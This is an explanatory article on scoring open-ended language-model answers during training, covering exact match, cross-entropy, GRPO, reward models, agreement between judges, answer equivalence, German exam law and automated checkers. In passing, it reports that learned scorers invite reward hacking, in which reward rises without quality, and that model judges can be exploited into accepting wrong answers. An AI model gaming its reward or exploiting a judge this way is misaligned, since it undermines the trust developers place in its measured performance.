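# Feedback on open-ended answers: replacing exact match with human judgement of correctness

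## How training scores an answer, and where matching the reference goes wrong

In machine learning, feedback on open-ended answers means marking answers that have no single correct wording. The answers come from language models, programs that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible answer. Developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of existing text. The model then holds a great deal of information but is poor at answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) points out that it may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A further stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check a sum, but no program has a list of every good answer to "Why did the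 Roman Republic fall?", so a person, or something standing in for a person, has to judge.

The learner is the model being trained. The technical literature also calls it the policy and writes it π(y | x), the probability of answer y given question x. A reference answer, y*, is one that somebody wrote or approved in advance. An acceptable answer is one that a competent judge would accept, whether or not it resembles the reference. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) write the set of acceptable answers to a question as σ(x) = {y : r(x, y) = 1}, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A maths problem may have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach, detail, wording and punctuation, and the learner has to produce only one of them. The reference is also just one of them, and most of the trouble with matching comes from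 treating it as the only acceptable answer.

### Two calculations under one name

"Exact-match loss" can mean either of two calculations. One is cross-entropy on the words of a reference, the standard loss for training by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT):

L = −log π(y* | x) = −Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

The developer feeds the learner the reference answer one token at a time and adjusts the learner to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. The learner doesn't generate an answer of its own during this training.

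The other calculation is a reward. The learner writes its own answer, y, and a program standardizes capitals and spaces before comparing it with the reference. The score is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many attempts, this exact-match reward is π(y* | x), the probability that the learner produces the reference.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that imitating a reference with cross-entropy is closely related to training on an exact-match reward. The gradient (the direction in which training moves the learner) of the average exact-match reward is π(y* | x) · ∇log π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability that the learner produces the reference. Cross-entropy training moves the learner in the same direction but without that factor, so it amounts to training on an exact-match reward multiplied by 1/π(y* | x). The factor matters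 most for long answers. A learner that gives each token of a 50-token reference a probability of one half will produce the whole reference less than once in a quadrillion attempts. It would almost never receive an exact-match reward, while cross-entropy would train it at full strength from the first example.

That strength is also a drawback, because training pushes the model hardest where the reference is least like anything it would write. Wu and colleagues tried to cancel the extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. On five maths benchmarks, their method raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 15.9 to 31.6, while ordinary cross-entropy training raised it only to 18.0. Perhaps the model already had workable ways of solving these problems, and much of ordinary training pushed it towards someone else's phrasing. The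 result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

### When the worse model has the lower loss

Take one question, one reference and two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the reference wording | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability on other correct wordings | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability on wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cross-entropy on the reference | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Average exact-match reward | 0.1 | 0.2 |
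| How often the answer is correct | 90% | 20% |

The losses are −ln 0.1 for Model A and −ln 0.2 for Model B. Model B has the lower loss and the higher exact-match reward, even though it is wrong four times out of five. Neither calculation includes the 0.8 that Model A puts on other correct wordings, so Model A would score the same if that probability were on nonsense.

Part of the problem is having only one reference. Suppose a second writer supplies a different correct wording, to which A gives a probability of 0.1 and B gives 0.001, a generous estimate for B. A's average loss stays at 2.30 and B's rises to 4.26, so A now ranks above B. But a training set usually has one reference per question, and for an essay no practical number of references would cover all the acceptable answers.

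Joshi and colleagues prove that likelihood training can fail at any sample size, even when every demonstration is correct. In a small example, there are 20 possible answers and two candidate rules for which are correct. The true rule accepts eleven answers and the false rule accepts ten. They overlap in one answer, which is the only one the demonstrator ever gives. The learner chooses between two policies, each spreading its probability evenly over the answers one rule accepts. The demonstrated answer has probability 1/11 under the true rule's policy and 1/10 under the false rule's. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule's policy however many demonstrations there are, and the learner is right one time in ten.

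Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the maximum likelihood objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932". If a learner gives "opened" a probability of 0.6 and "was inaugurated" 0.4, its loss at that word is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If it gives "1932" a probability of 0.6 and "1923" 0.4, its loss at the date is also 0.51, even though a reader would mind the wrong date far more than the different verb. They also note that the objective pushes the learner to put probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones.

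A reward based on the reference's probability is also sensitive to wording. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) let the learner reason, put the reference where its final answer would go, and reward reasoning that makes the reference more probable. When they combined the token probabilities by multiplying them, small differences in wording changed the score a lot. For example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.18, and changing the 0.01 to 0.05 raises it to 0.32. They adopted the plain average instead, which the same change raises only from 0.54 to 0.55. This is an improvement, but *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that work of this kind tested answers of only about ten words.

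### Where imitation still earns its place

References are still useful. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual justification for cross-entropy, which is that its average is lowest only when the learner's probabilities equal the true ones. A learner that reproduces the whole spread of a good demonstrator's answers will be right as often as the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues bound the learner's shortfall when the demonstrator is always correct and follows one of a known collection of |Π| possible answering habits. After m examples, the learner falls short by at most 6·ln(2|Π|/δ)/m, with probability 1 − δ. For a thousand habits, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.6 of a percentage point. Requiring the habit to belong to a known collection is demanding, because how particular people write is harder to pin down than what makes an answer correct.

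Imitation is good at teaching form. Verma recommends it for teaching a format, a tone or a fixed procedure, and describes a run in which the share of reference tokens predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps without problems. He also argues that a model trained by imitation can at best equal its demonstrator. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) disputes this as a general claim. According to the paper, imitation is weak when the demonstrations are narrow or poor, but the same loss also works on answers found by search or filtered using a reward, which may be better than anything a person wrote. The second view seems right, though something still has to filter the answers.

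### A score is enough

Reinforcement learning does not require a reference. The learner writes an answer, a scorer returns a number r(x, y), and training raises the average of that number. The gradient of this average is the average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) over the learner's own answers, so training makes each answer more probable in proportion to its score. Williams published the classical form of this policy gradient, REINFORCE, in 1992. The reference y* does not appear in the gradient. The scorer may use a reference, but it can also be a test suite or a person's judgement. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) starts from the observation that many instructions have no single exact check, so the reward must come from the question and the answer alone.

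A common version is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as an alternative that takes less compute than methods that train a second network to estimate how well the learner should be doing. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with their average. Suppose the question is why the sky looks blue, the reference is "Air scatters blue light more than red", and a human marks four sampled answers.

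| Sampled answer | Human's score | Advantage | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air molecules scatter short wavelengths most, and blue is short. | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| It reflects the oceans. | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Oxygen is a blue gas. | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sunlight bounces about in the atmosphere, blue far more than red. | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

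Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean of 1, 0, 0, 1 is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation this way, dividing the sum of the squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by one less would give advantages of ±0.87. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the two good answers more probable and those of the two bad ones less probable. GRPO also clips the change to limit how far a single batch can move the learner, and adds a penalty for drifting from a fixed earlier copy of the model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that GRPO without these refinements is REINFORCE.

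The last column of the table shows the scores exact match would have given. All four are 0, so each equals the mean and the model would learn nothing from the step. The same would happen if all four scores were perfect. Verma reports a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task, and on the dashboard this looked much like stable training. With exact match on open questions, the reward can stay at 0 even when the answers are good. Imitation often comes first because it brings the model to the point where some attempts succeed, though it isn't strictly necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, trained by GRPO with no imitation stage. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

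The choice of scorer matters a great deal. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models that take in both sound and text, rewarding them for matching the right option in multiple-choice questions about recordings. With GRPO, one model gained 14.8 points on a standard benchmark, and it still gained 11.2 when the researchers replaced the test recordings with silence. Some of the improvement came from following the answer format, as answers outside the listed options fell from 17.2% to 7.6%. The gains largely disappeared when the researchers removed the options and checked free answers for equivalence instead.

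*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training against a correctness checker with training against a learned scorer of general quality. With the checker, the quality of open-ended answers stayed low whichever questions the learner practised on. With the learned scorer, results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended replies, rose from 34.3 when the practice questions were all maths to 61.2 when they were all ordinary chat requests. The choice of scorer mattered little on maths and code. A checker is therefore a sound choice for questions it can check, but is not enough for open-ended ones.

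### Three ways to use a human

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls a training signal "algorithmic" when a program can generate it and "human" when a person must. It separates out tasks beyond human scale, where even a person's help yields no usable signal. For tasks within a person's reach, a developer can use that person's help in three ways, all of which appear in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues).

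In *direct supervision*, a human evaluates the learner's outputs, and the learner is trained to get higher evaluations. The blue-sky example works this way. The human has to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to be able to write one. The method is weak when the human knows less than the learner about how an answer was produced.

In *imitation*, the human writes answers and the learner copies them. This fails where the human can do things the learner can't. For example, an experienced doctor may give a correct diagnosis in one line. A learner that copies this style without the doctor's knowledge will produce confident guesses. Its best available answer would be longer and more cautious, but no demonstration contains that answer because the doctor never needed it.

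In *inferring a reward*, or inverse reinforcement learning, the developer uses demonstrations to work out what the human seems to be aiming at, and trains the learner towards that. Joshi and colleagues analyse a theoretical case in which the learner keeps a list of candidate rules for what counts as correct, all with equal weight at the start. It gives the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight, then sees a demonstrator's answer, but gets no feedback on whether its own was right. It deletes every rule that rejects the demonstration, and doubles the weight of every surviving rule that rejects its own answer. The total weight never grows, while each wrong answer doubles the weight of the true rule, so with 1,024 candidate rules the learner can make at most ten mistakes. This bound is of little practical use for large models because, counting 32 bits per parameter as they suggest,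 the limit for a scorer with a billion parameters is 32 billion mistakes.

Demonstrations can also fail to show how to trade one quality against another. If the human's answers are always both short and accurate, they don't show which quality to give up when the learner can't manage both. And if the inferred reward is a function that scores answers, the developer has still built a judge, with the weaknesses of direct supervision. Judging therefore remains the central problem for open-ended answers.

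### Five million answers to mark

Marking every answer by hand would take too long. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. At one minute each, a human marker would need nearly 89,000 hours, or some 44 working years, and some answers ran to tens of thousands of tokens, which would take longer to mark. The marking must also happen during training, because the updated model produces the next batch of answers.

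In 2017, Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" and proposed an alternative that most later work follows. They asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game, trained a separate network to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the learner's reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. On the simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari games were harder, and on some of them the method fell well short.

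A reward model is a network that predicts human judgements. For language, developers usually take an existing language model, replace the part that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and train it until its numbers fit a collection of human judgements. It can then score any answer in a single run. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model to train summarizers whose output people preferred to the human-written references.

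Developers can also skip the training and use a general language model as a judge. They give it the question, the answer and some instructions, perhaps with a reference or a list of criteria, and ask for a verdict. Chen and colleagues used a model judge for their free-answer test. A judge's verdicts can also be used to train a reward model. For general questions, *DeepSeek-R1* used another DeepSeek model, rather than human markers, to compare pairs of answers four times each with the order shuffled. It then trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. For maths and code, it kept to rule-based checks after finding that learned scorers invite reward hacking, where the reward rises but the quality does not.

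### Measuring whether judges agree

A stand-in for human judges is useful only if its verdicts resemble theirs, and human judges disagree among themselves. The simplest measure of agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict. Stiennon and colleagues found that their hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and that the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

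Luck inflates such figures. Chance-corrected agreement, of which Cohen's kappa is the best-known form, removes it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two judges who chose at random between two summaries in random order would agree half the time, so 77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.54 and 73% gives 0.46. The correction lowers the score more when one verdict is common. If two judges each accept 90% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

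When judges give graded scores, rank correlation measures how similarly they order the answers. Suppose a human ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model judge ranks the same answers 2, 1, 3, 4. They agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho, which is calculated from the squared differences in rank, is 0.8. Both range from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

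Rank correlation ignores how generous a judge is, so one who adds two marks to every answer still scores a perfect 1. For GRPO this is mostly harmless, because subtracting the group's mean removes the extra marks. A judge who puts answers in the wrong order does damage, because the learner then moves towards the worse answer. A high figure on any of these measures shows consistency, but it doesn't show validity, which is whether the score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. For example, two judges who both favour long answers will agree very well.

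## When a different answer is still correct

Two judges need to judge the same thing before they can agree, and the narrowest question to ask them is whether the learner's answer could replace the reference. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) calls this relation answer equivalence. An answer is equivalent if it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading and no excessive padding. Relevance depends on the question and the context, which in the paper's data was a Wikipedia passage containing the answer.

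When asked why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, one system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". The reference answer was "location". The system's answer earns full credit because it keeps that information and adds something useful. The comparison is not symmetric, so if the longer answer had been the reference, "location" would have failed for leaving out the explanation. An answer can also improve on the reference by dropping something irrelevant or misleading.

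The question can supply information that the answer leaves out. For "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question already mentions teachers. In answer to a question about schools, the two would mean different things. Bulian and colleagues looked through 100 random examples and found that only two or three percent needed a close reading of the passage. In one of these, which asked who Tesla thought would run the world, "Queen Bees" can replace "women" only because the passage uses it as a metaphor. The date can also matter, since "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are the same answer to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

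### Counting shared words

Exact match rejects every one of these answers. The usual softer alternative is token F1, which measures how many tokens two answers share:

F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in the reference + tokens in the new answer)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the new answer's tokens that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the new answer). If a question has several references, the program keeps the highest score. F1 ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" scores a perfect 1 against "the man bit the dog".

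Bulian and colleagues collected cases in which F1 goes wrong in both directions.

| Question (shortened) | Reference | New answer | F1 | Can it replace the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| Did Tesla graduate? | no | He never graduated from the university | 0 | Yes |
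| What is typical of Southern California's weather, besides sun? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| How do NP and co-NP relate? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | No |

The last row concerns classes of computing problems. The two answers have six tokens each and share five, so F1 is 10/12, or 0.83 (the paper prints 0.84). Most researchers believe both statements, but "P is not equal to NP" answers a different question.

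F1 can do more harm than exact match when used as a reward. Suppose a learner answers the sea-level question once with "0.5–1.4 m" and once with "50–140 m". The second answer is a hundred times too high, but it scores 0.5 because it shares one of its two tokens with the reference, while the correct answer scores 0. In a group of just these two, GRPO would give the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the right one −1. Exact match would be better here because it would score both 0, and the learner would learn nothing from either answer.

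Developers often turn F1 into a verdict by accepting every answer that scores above a threshold, but the best threshold varies with the data. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, marked 1,688 answers to reading-comprehension questions by hand. The F1 verdicts differed from theirs on 303 answers at a threshold of 0.3, on 51 at 0.5 and on 100 at 0.7. On the data of Bulian and colleagues, however, a threshold of 0.5 gave the right verdict 76% of the time, while 0.2, the best threshold on their training examples, raised that to about 83%. Developers therefore need human verdicts to choose a threshold, even though F1 was meant to make those verdicts unnecessary.

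### What human raters accepted

To see how often matching fails, Bulian and colleagues ran several question-answering systems on questions from SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They set aside the answers that matched a reference exactly and showed the rest to human raters, along with the question, the passage and the reference. Raters first said whether the new answer was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, they said whether it conveyed at least the same information, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Raters who said no then said whether the answer left something out, added something or did both. An earlier version of the questions asked only whether one answer could be used in place of the other, and raters were often confused about the details. The final version avoids the word "equivalent",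 which people interpret in different ways.

The raters gave 23,260 ratings on 17,655 pairs of answers and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. They accepted 40% of the non-matching answers from BiDAF, an older system, and about two thirds of those from XLNet and Luke, which were much stronger. Three systems are not many, but the pattern makes sense because a better system makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the answers that exact match rejects are correct. The same would happen as a learner improves during training.

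Agreement was high. Two raters who saw the same pair gave the same verdict 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Agreement was measured on the 2,503 pairs that had more than one rater, mostly answers from XLNet. The alpha is well above the kappa of 0.54 for the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but checking a short answer against a reference is plausibly the easier job.

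The ratings also give a better estimate of how accurate the systems were.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 80.8% | 83.3% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| Luke | 89.8% | 95.0% | 96.8% |

Exact match understates accuracy by 7 to 12 points. It gives XLNet an error rate of 11.4%, while the raters put it at 3.3%. It also puts Luke about a point ahead of XLNet, a lead that almost disappears when people do the marking. F1 comes within about 2.5 points of the raters' scores, but only because these questions had three reference answers each on average. With one reference per question, as is usual in training, F1 falls nine or ten points short. Bulian and colleagues then trained a small model on the ratings to make the same judgement automatically.

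SQuAD systems copy short phrases out of a passage, while chat models write sentences. To study what exact match misses in chat models' answers, Li and colleagues had two annotators mark 250 answers from three language models. About 90% of the answers were correct but failed exact match. The main cause, at 52.4%, was extra correct information. For example, asked whom an actress played in the film *A Patch of Blue*, a model replied "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy", when the reference was "Selina D'Arcy". This answer has an F1 score of 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it too. The 250 answers came from cases on which trained checkers had disagreed with each other, so the 90% is not a reliable estimate of how often exact match fails in general. Extra information is still plausible as the main cause, because a model that answers in sentences will nearly always add something.

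Equivalence is also hardest to judge when an answer adds information to the reference. Li and colleagues adapted their marking rules from quiz competitions. Under these rules, "August 3, 2009" is acceptable where the reference is "2009", but "beetle and formicidae" is not acceptable for "beetle", because formicidae, the ants, are wrong. A judge can't learn that from the reference alone, and the more a learner adds, the less of its answer the reference can confirm. Bulian and colleagues raise the same worry about models that write freely, which may add a middle name or an exact date that nothing in the passage supports.

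### Equivalent, correct and good

An answer is equivalent if it can replace the reference. It is correct if it is true and answers the question, regardless of the reference. It is good to the extent that it is clear, well argued, complete and useful. When the reference is correct, an equivalent answer will normally be correct too, but a correct answer need not be equivalent to the reference.

Li and colleagues give the example of a question asking when the Golden State Warriors won the NBA championship, with 2015 and 2017 as the references. "2022" is also correct, but it isn't equivalent to either year. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* asked for a fibre-optic instrument that a surgeon might use to look inside you, expecting "laparoscope". It first rejected "endoscope" and later accepted it. An endoscope is the broader category, so the answer arguably leaves out information in the reference, but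 it fits the question as asked. Bulian and colleagues chose to credit only answers equivalent to a reference. This makes judging easier, but when the list of references is incomplete, the learner still gets no credit for some correct answers.

A wrong reference is worse than an incomplete one, because an equivalence check then accepts answers that repeat the mistake and rejects correct ones. Wrong references are not rare. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to write training examples, they discarded 65 for false references or invalid questions. Human examiners make such mistakes too. Guidance from DH.NRW, an alliance of universities in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, includes the rule that the option marked as correct in a multiple-choice exam must actually be correct. To catch a wrong reference, a judge needs permission to overrule it and enough knowledge to do so, which removes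 much of the convenience of having a reference.

The learner's answer may also be better than the reference. For a SQuAD question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", but raters also accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", which is more informative. For the question of what a Turing machine emulates, the reference was "a computer", and a system answered "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer". Under answer equivalence such answers get full credit, but so does a copy of the reference. If GRPO samples one of each, they receive the same advantage, so training does not favour the better one. The summarizers of Stiennon and colleagues could surpass the human references because their reward came from comparisons of quality.

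An answer can also reach the right result by bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes correctly gets 1/4, but crossing out the threes in 13/35 gives 1/5, which is wrong. A judge who sees only the final answer has no grounds for rejecting 1/4. But rewarding the whole answer, including the reasoning, makes the learner more likely to cross out digits next time. Nagl (2026) makes a similar objection in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal answers: giving credit for bare results rewards guessing. Whether bad reasoning makes an answer incorrect or only poor depends on what the question asked for. Someone who wants a number may not care how the learner found it, but in a law exam the reasoning is most of the answer.

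### Several defensible answers

Law exams also raise the hardest case, a question on which competent people reach different conclusions. German courts have dealt with it in some detail because the state law examinations control entry to a profession and candidates who fail can sue. Examiners once had wide discretion, but the Federal Constitutional Court and the Federal Administrative Court narrowed it, as Rozek (2023) describes in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*.

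The central rule dates from a Constitutional Court decision of 1991. When nobody can say for certain which solution is right, the examiner has some freedom in marking, and the candidate has a matching freedom in answering, called *Antwortspielraum* (answer latitude). An examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons. In a note on a later decision, Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2018), the office that represents Bavaria in the administrative courts, explains that whether a view is defensible depends on the state of the discipline, so the examiner's own opinion doesn't settle the question.

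*Neubewertung schriftlicher Arbeiten der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2021), a ruling by Munich's administrative court (VG München), illustrates the difference between correctness and quality. The candidate had failed the first state law examination for the second time, with a written average of 3.75 points when the minimum was 3.80. In one of the disputed papers, on a right of first refusal, the candidate had examined who held the right before examining whether it existed. The examiner commented that the opposite order would have been more skilful, and the candidate's lawyer replied that the candidate's order was better. The court rejected the complaint. In its view, the examiner had not marked a usable solution as wrong, and how skilfully a candidate sets out an argument is for the examiner to judge.

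The court's reasoning suggests that the two kinds of judgement need different treatment. Someone with the right knowledge can classify a technical answer as right, wrong or at least defensible, and a court can call in an expert to check. Judgements about points, the seriousness of a mistake and the quality of the presentation depend on examiners' experience of marking comparable papers, and courts check only whether the examiners overstepped their limits. IHK's *Prüfungspraxis*, a newsletter in which German chambers of industry and commerce advise their examiners, makes the same distinction. It treats defensibility as a yes-or-no matter that doesn't depend on who is marking, but accepts that some examiners may be stricter than others. If this is right, when two examiners disagree about whether an answer is defensible, one of them must be wrong, but both might be right when they disagree about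 how good it is.

According to Nagl, answer latitude protects the result, "not the mark", so a defensible but weakly argued solution can earn less than a stronger one. A candidate who challenges a marking has to point to literature that supports the solution. But according to the IHK guidance, the model answer does not bind examiners, they may not reject a solution merely for departing from it, and a different method that completely solves the task earns full points.

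A reference answer usually follows one path, so comparing answers with it can count against correct ones that follow another. In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions that Nagl helped to build, a model judge compared answers with a reference solution. It disagreed most with human graders on presentation and on results reached by a different path. Unlike exact match, the judge could read for meaning, but a solution that takes the other side of a legal dispute does mean something different from the reference. Testing whether the two are equivalent therefore can't establish whether the solution is correct. The judge has to determine whether it is defensible, which requires knowing the field.

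That test also works only in fields with some agreement on what counts as a serious argument. A judge can check an unusual explanation for the fall of the Roman Republic against the scholarly literature. There is no such literature for a birthday poem, so calling one "defensible" means very little.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Long answers add a complication, because one step often depends on another. In German law, a mistake that results from an earlier one is called a *Folgefehler*, or follow-on error. In an arithmetic example from the IHK guidance, the candidate has to add 27 and 25, then add 13 to the result. The correct answers are 52 and 65, but the candidate gets 51 and 64. Both answers are wrong, but the candidate made only one mistake, because 51 + 13 is 64.

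According to Nagl, the legal rule is that an examiner may not penalize the same mistake twice. If a later passage is wrong only because of an earlier decision, the examiner decides how much weight the follow-on error should still carry. A fresh mistake in the later passage counts separately. This rule is distinct from answer latitude. Suppose a case raises a second issue only if the answer to the first is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has made no mistake and need not discuss the second issue unless the task asks for it anyway. If the no is wrong, the candidate has made one mistake, and the examiner should judge what follows against that decision.

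According to the IHK guidance, a second deduction is not automatically unlawful, and examiners have no general duty to reward a correct method that leads to a wrong result. But deducting points for every follow-on error as a matter of principle would be arbitrary. In the example, a second deduction would be hard to justify. It would be easier to justify if the first result had been so implausible that the candidate should have noticed, or if the rest of the work were fragmentary and superficial. The examiner therefore has to read past the first mistake to decide whether a second deduction is justified.

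A check on the final result skips that reading. It gives 64 a score of 0, the same as it would give a random number. If other answers in the group reach 65, training makes every part of this answer less probable, including the correct addition of 51 and 13.

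## Checking an answer against a reference

During training, a program must check millions of times whether the learner's answer could replace the reference. The simplest checkers compare characters or words and use almost no compute. The most capable are language models that are given both answers, but they are slower and can be led to accept wrong answers.

| Checker | How it decides | What it can recognize | What it gets wrong |
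|---|---|---|---|
| String rules | Cleans up both answers and compares them, sometimes after parsing formulas | 1/2 and 0.5 | Names and units that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Word overlap (F1, ROUGE) | Counts shared words or phrases | Reordered or slightly padded answers | Synonyms, and one-word changes that reverse the meaning |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | Compares lists of numbers that represent words in context | Many synonyms | Answers that are similar but not equivalent |
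| Trained classifier (BEM) | Predicts how a human would rate the pair | Rewordings like those in its training data | Long answers and unsupported extra detail |
| Model judge | Follows an instruction to compare the two answers | Converted units, roundings, other names | Answers that exploit its weaknesses, and correct answers that differ in substance from the reference |

### Rules, shared words and vectors

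The usual maths checkers extract the final answer and remove the formatting, and the better ones also parse formulas. They still fail to match many equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). Somebody has to foresee each such case and write a rule for it.

Small differences between rules can also change which answers are accepted. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checkers. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000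 or more. Rules like these also can't check many questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real exam problems in maths, and 45.4% of exam questions across many subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules could check.

Word-overlap metrics can score any pair of texts. ROUGE, a family of metrics common in summarization research, resembles token F1 but can also take account of phrases and word order. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe different events but still get high scores of 1 on ROUGE-1, 0.75 on ROUGE-2 and 0.6 on ROUGE-L.

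BERTScore compares vectors instead of words. A language model called BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, and tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. It can therefore match "car" with "automobile", but it can also match "1932" with "1923", because the two years have similar uses. Even with its best threshold, BERTScore agreed with the human ratings that Bulian and colleagues collected only about 71% of the time, compared with 83% for F1. Two answers can be similar in meaning without being equivalent, as with "rain" and "infrequent rain".

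Both kinds of metric matched legal experts' ratings poorly. In *Legal Case Document Summarization*, Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) had seven systems summarize the same five court documents, and asked two recent law graduates and a senior law academic to rate the 35 summaries from 0 to 5. They calculated how closely each metric's scores followed the experts' average ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with the experts |
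|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 |

These figures are rough, because each is an average of seven correlations over only five documents, and the experts' ratings correlated with one another at just 0.53. They also concern summaries rather than answers to questions. But Nagl cites a comparison of case-law analyses in which the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations, one of the worst faults in a legal text.

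Training on word overlap gives even worse results. Su and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model by rewarding its answers for their Jaccard similarity to the reference, which is the number of different words the two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. With one training method, this lowered the model's accuracy on school maths from 43.4% to 41.7%. Rewarding answers that contained the reference raised accuracy to 57.2%, and using a model as the judge raised it to 62.7%. With two other training methods, the overlap reward raised accuracy by one to three points.

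### A classifier trained on human ratings

Bulian and colleagues used 9,090 of their rated examples to train a classifier called BEM ("BERT matching"). Given the question, the reference and a new answer, it predicts whether a human would call the new answer equivalent to the reference. On test examples, BEM was right 90% of the time, not far below the 92% agreement between two human raters. A small model can do this because comparing two answers is easier than answering the question.

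A version of BEM given only the two answers was right on 89.3% of one system's answers, and adding the question raised this to 90.7%. Adding the Wikipedia passage as well lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because so few training examples depended on the passage. It also mattered which answer was the reference, since a symmetrized version of BEM was right on only 85% of the test examples.

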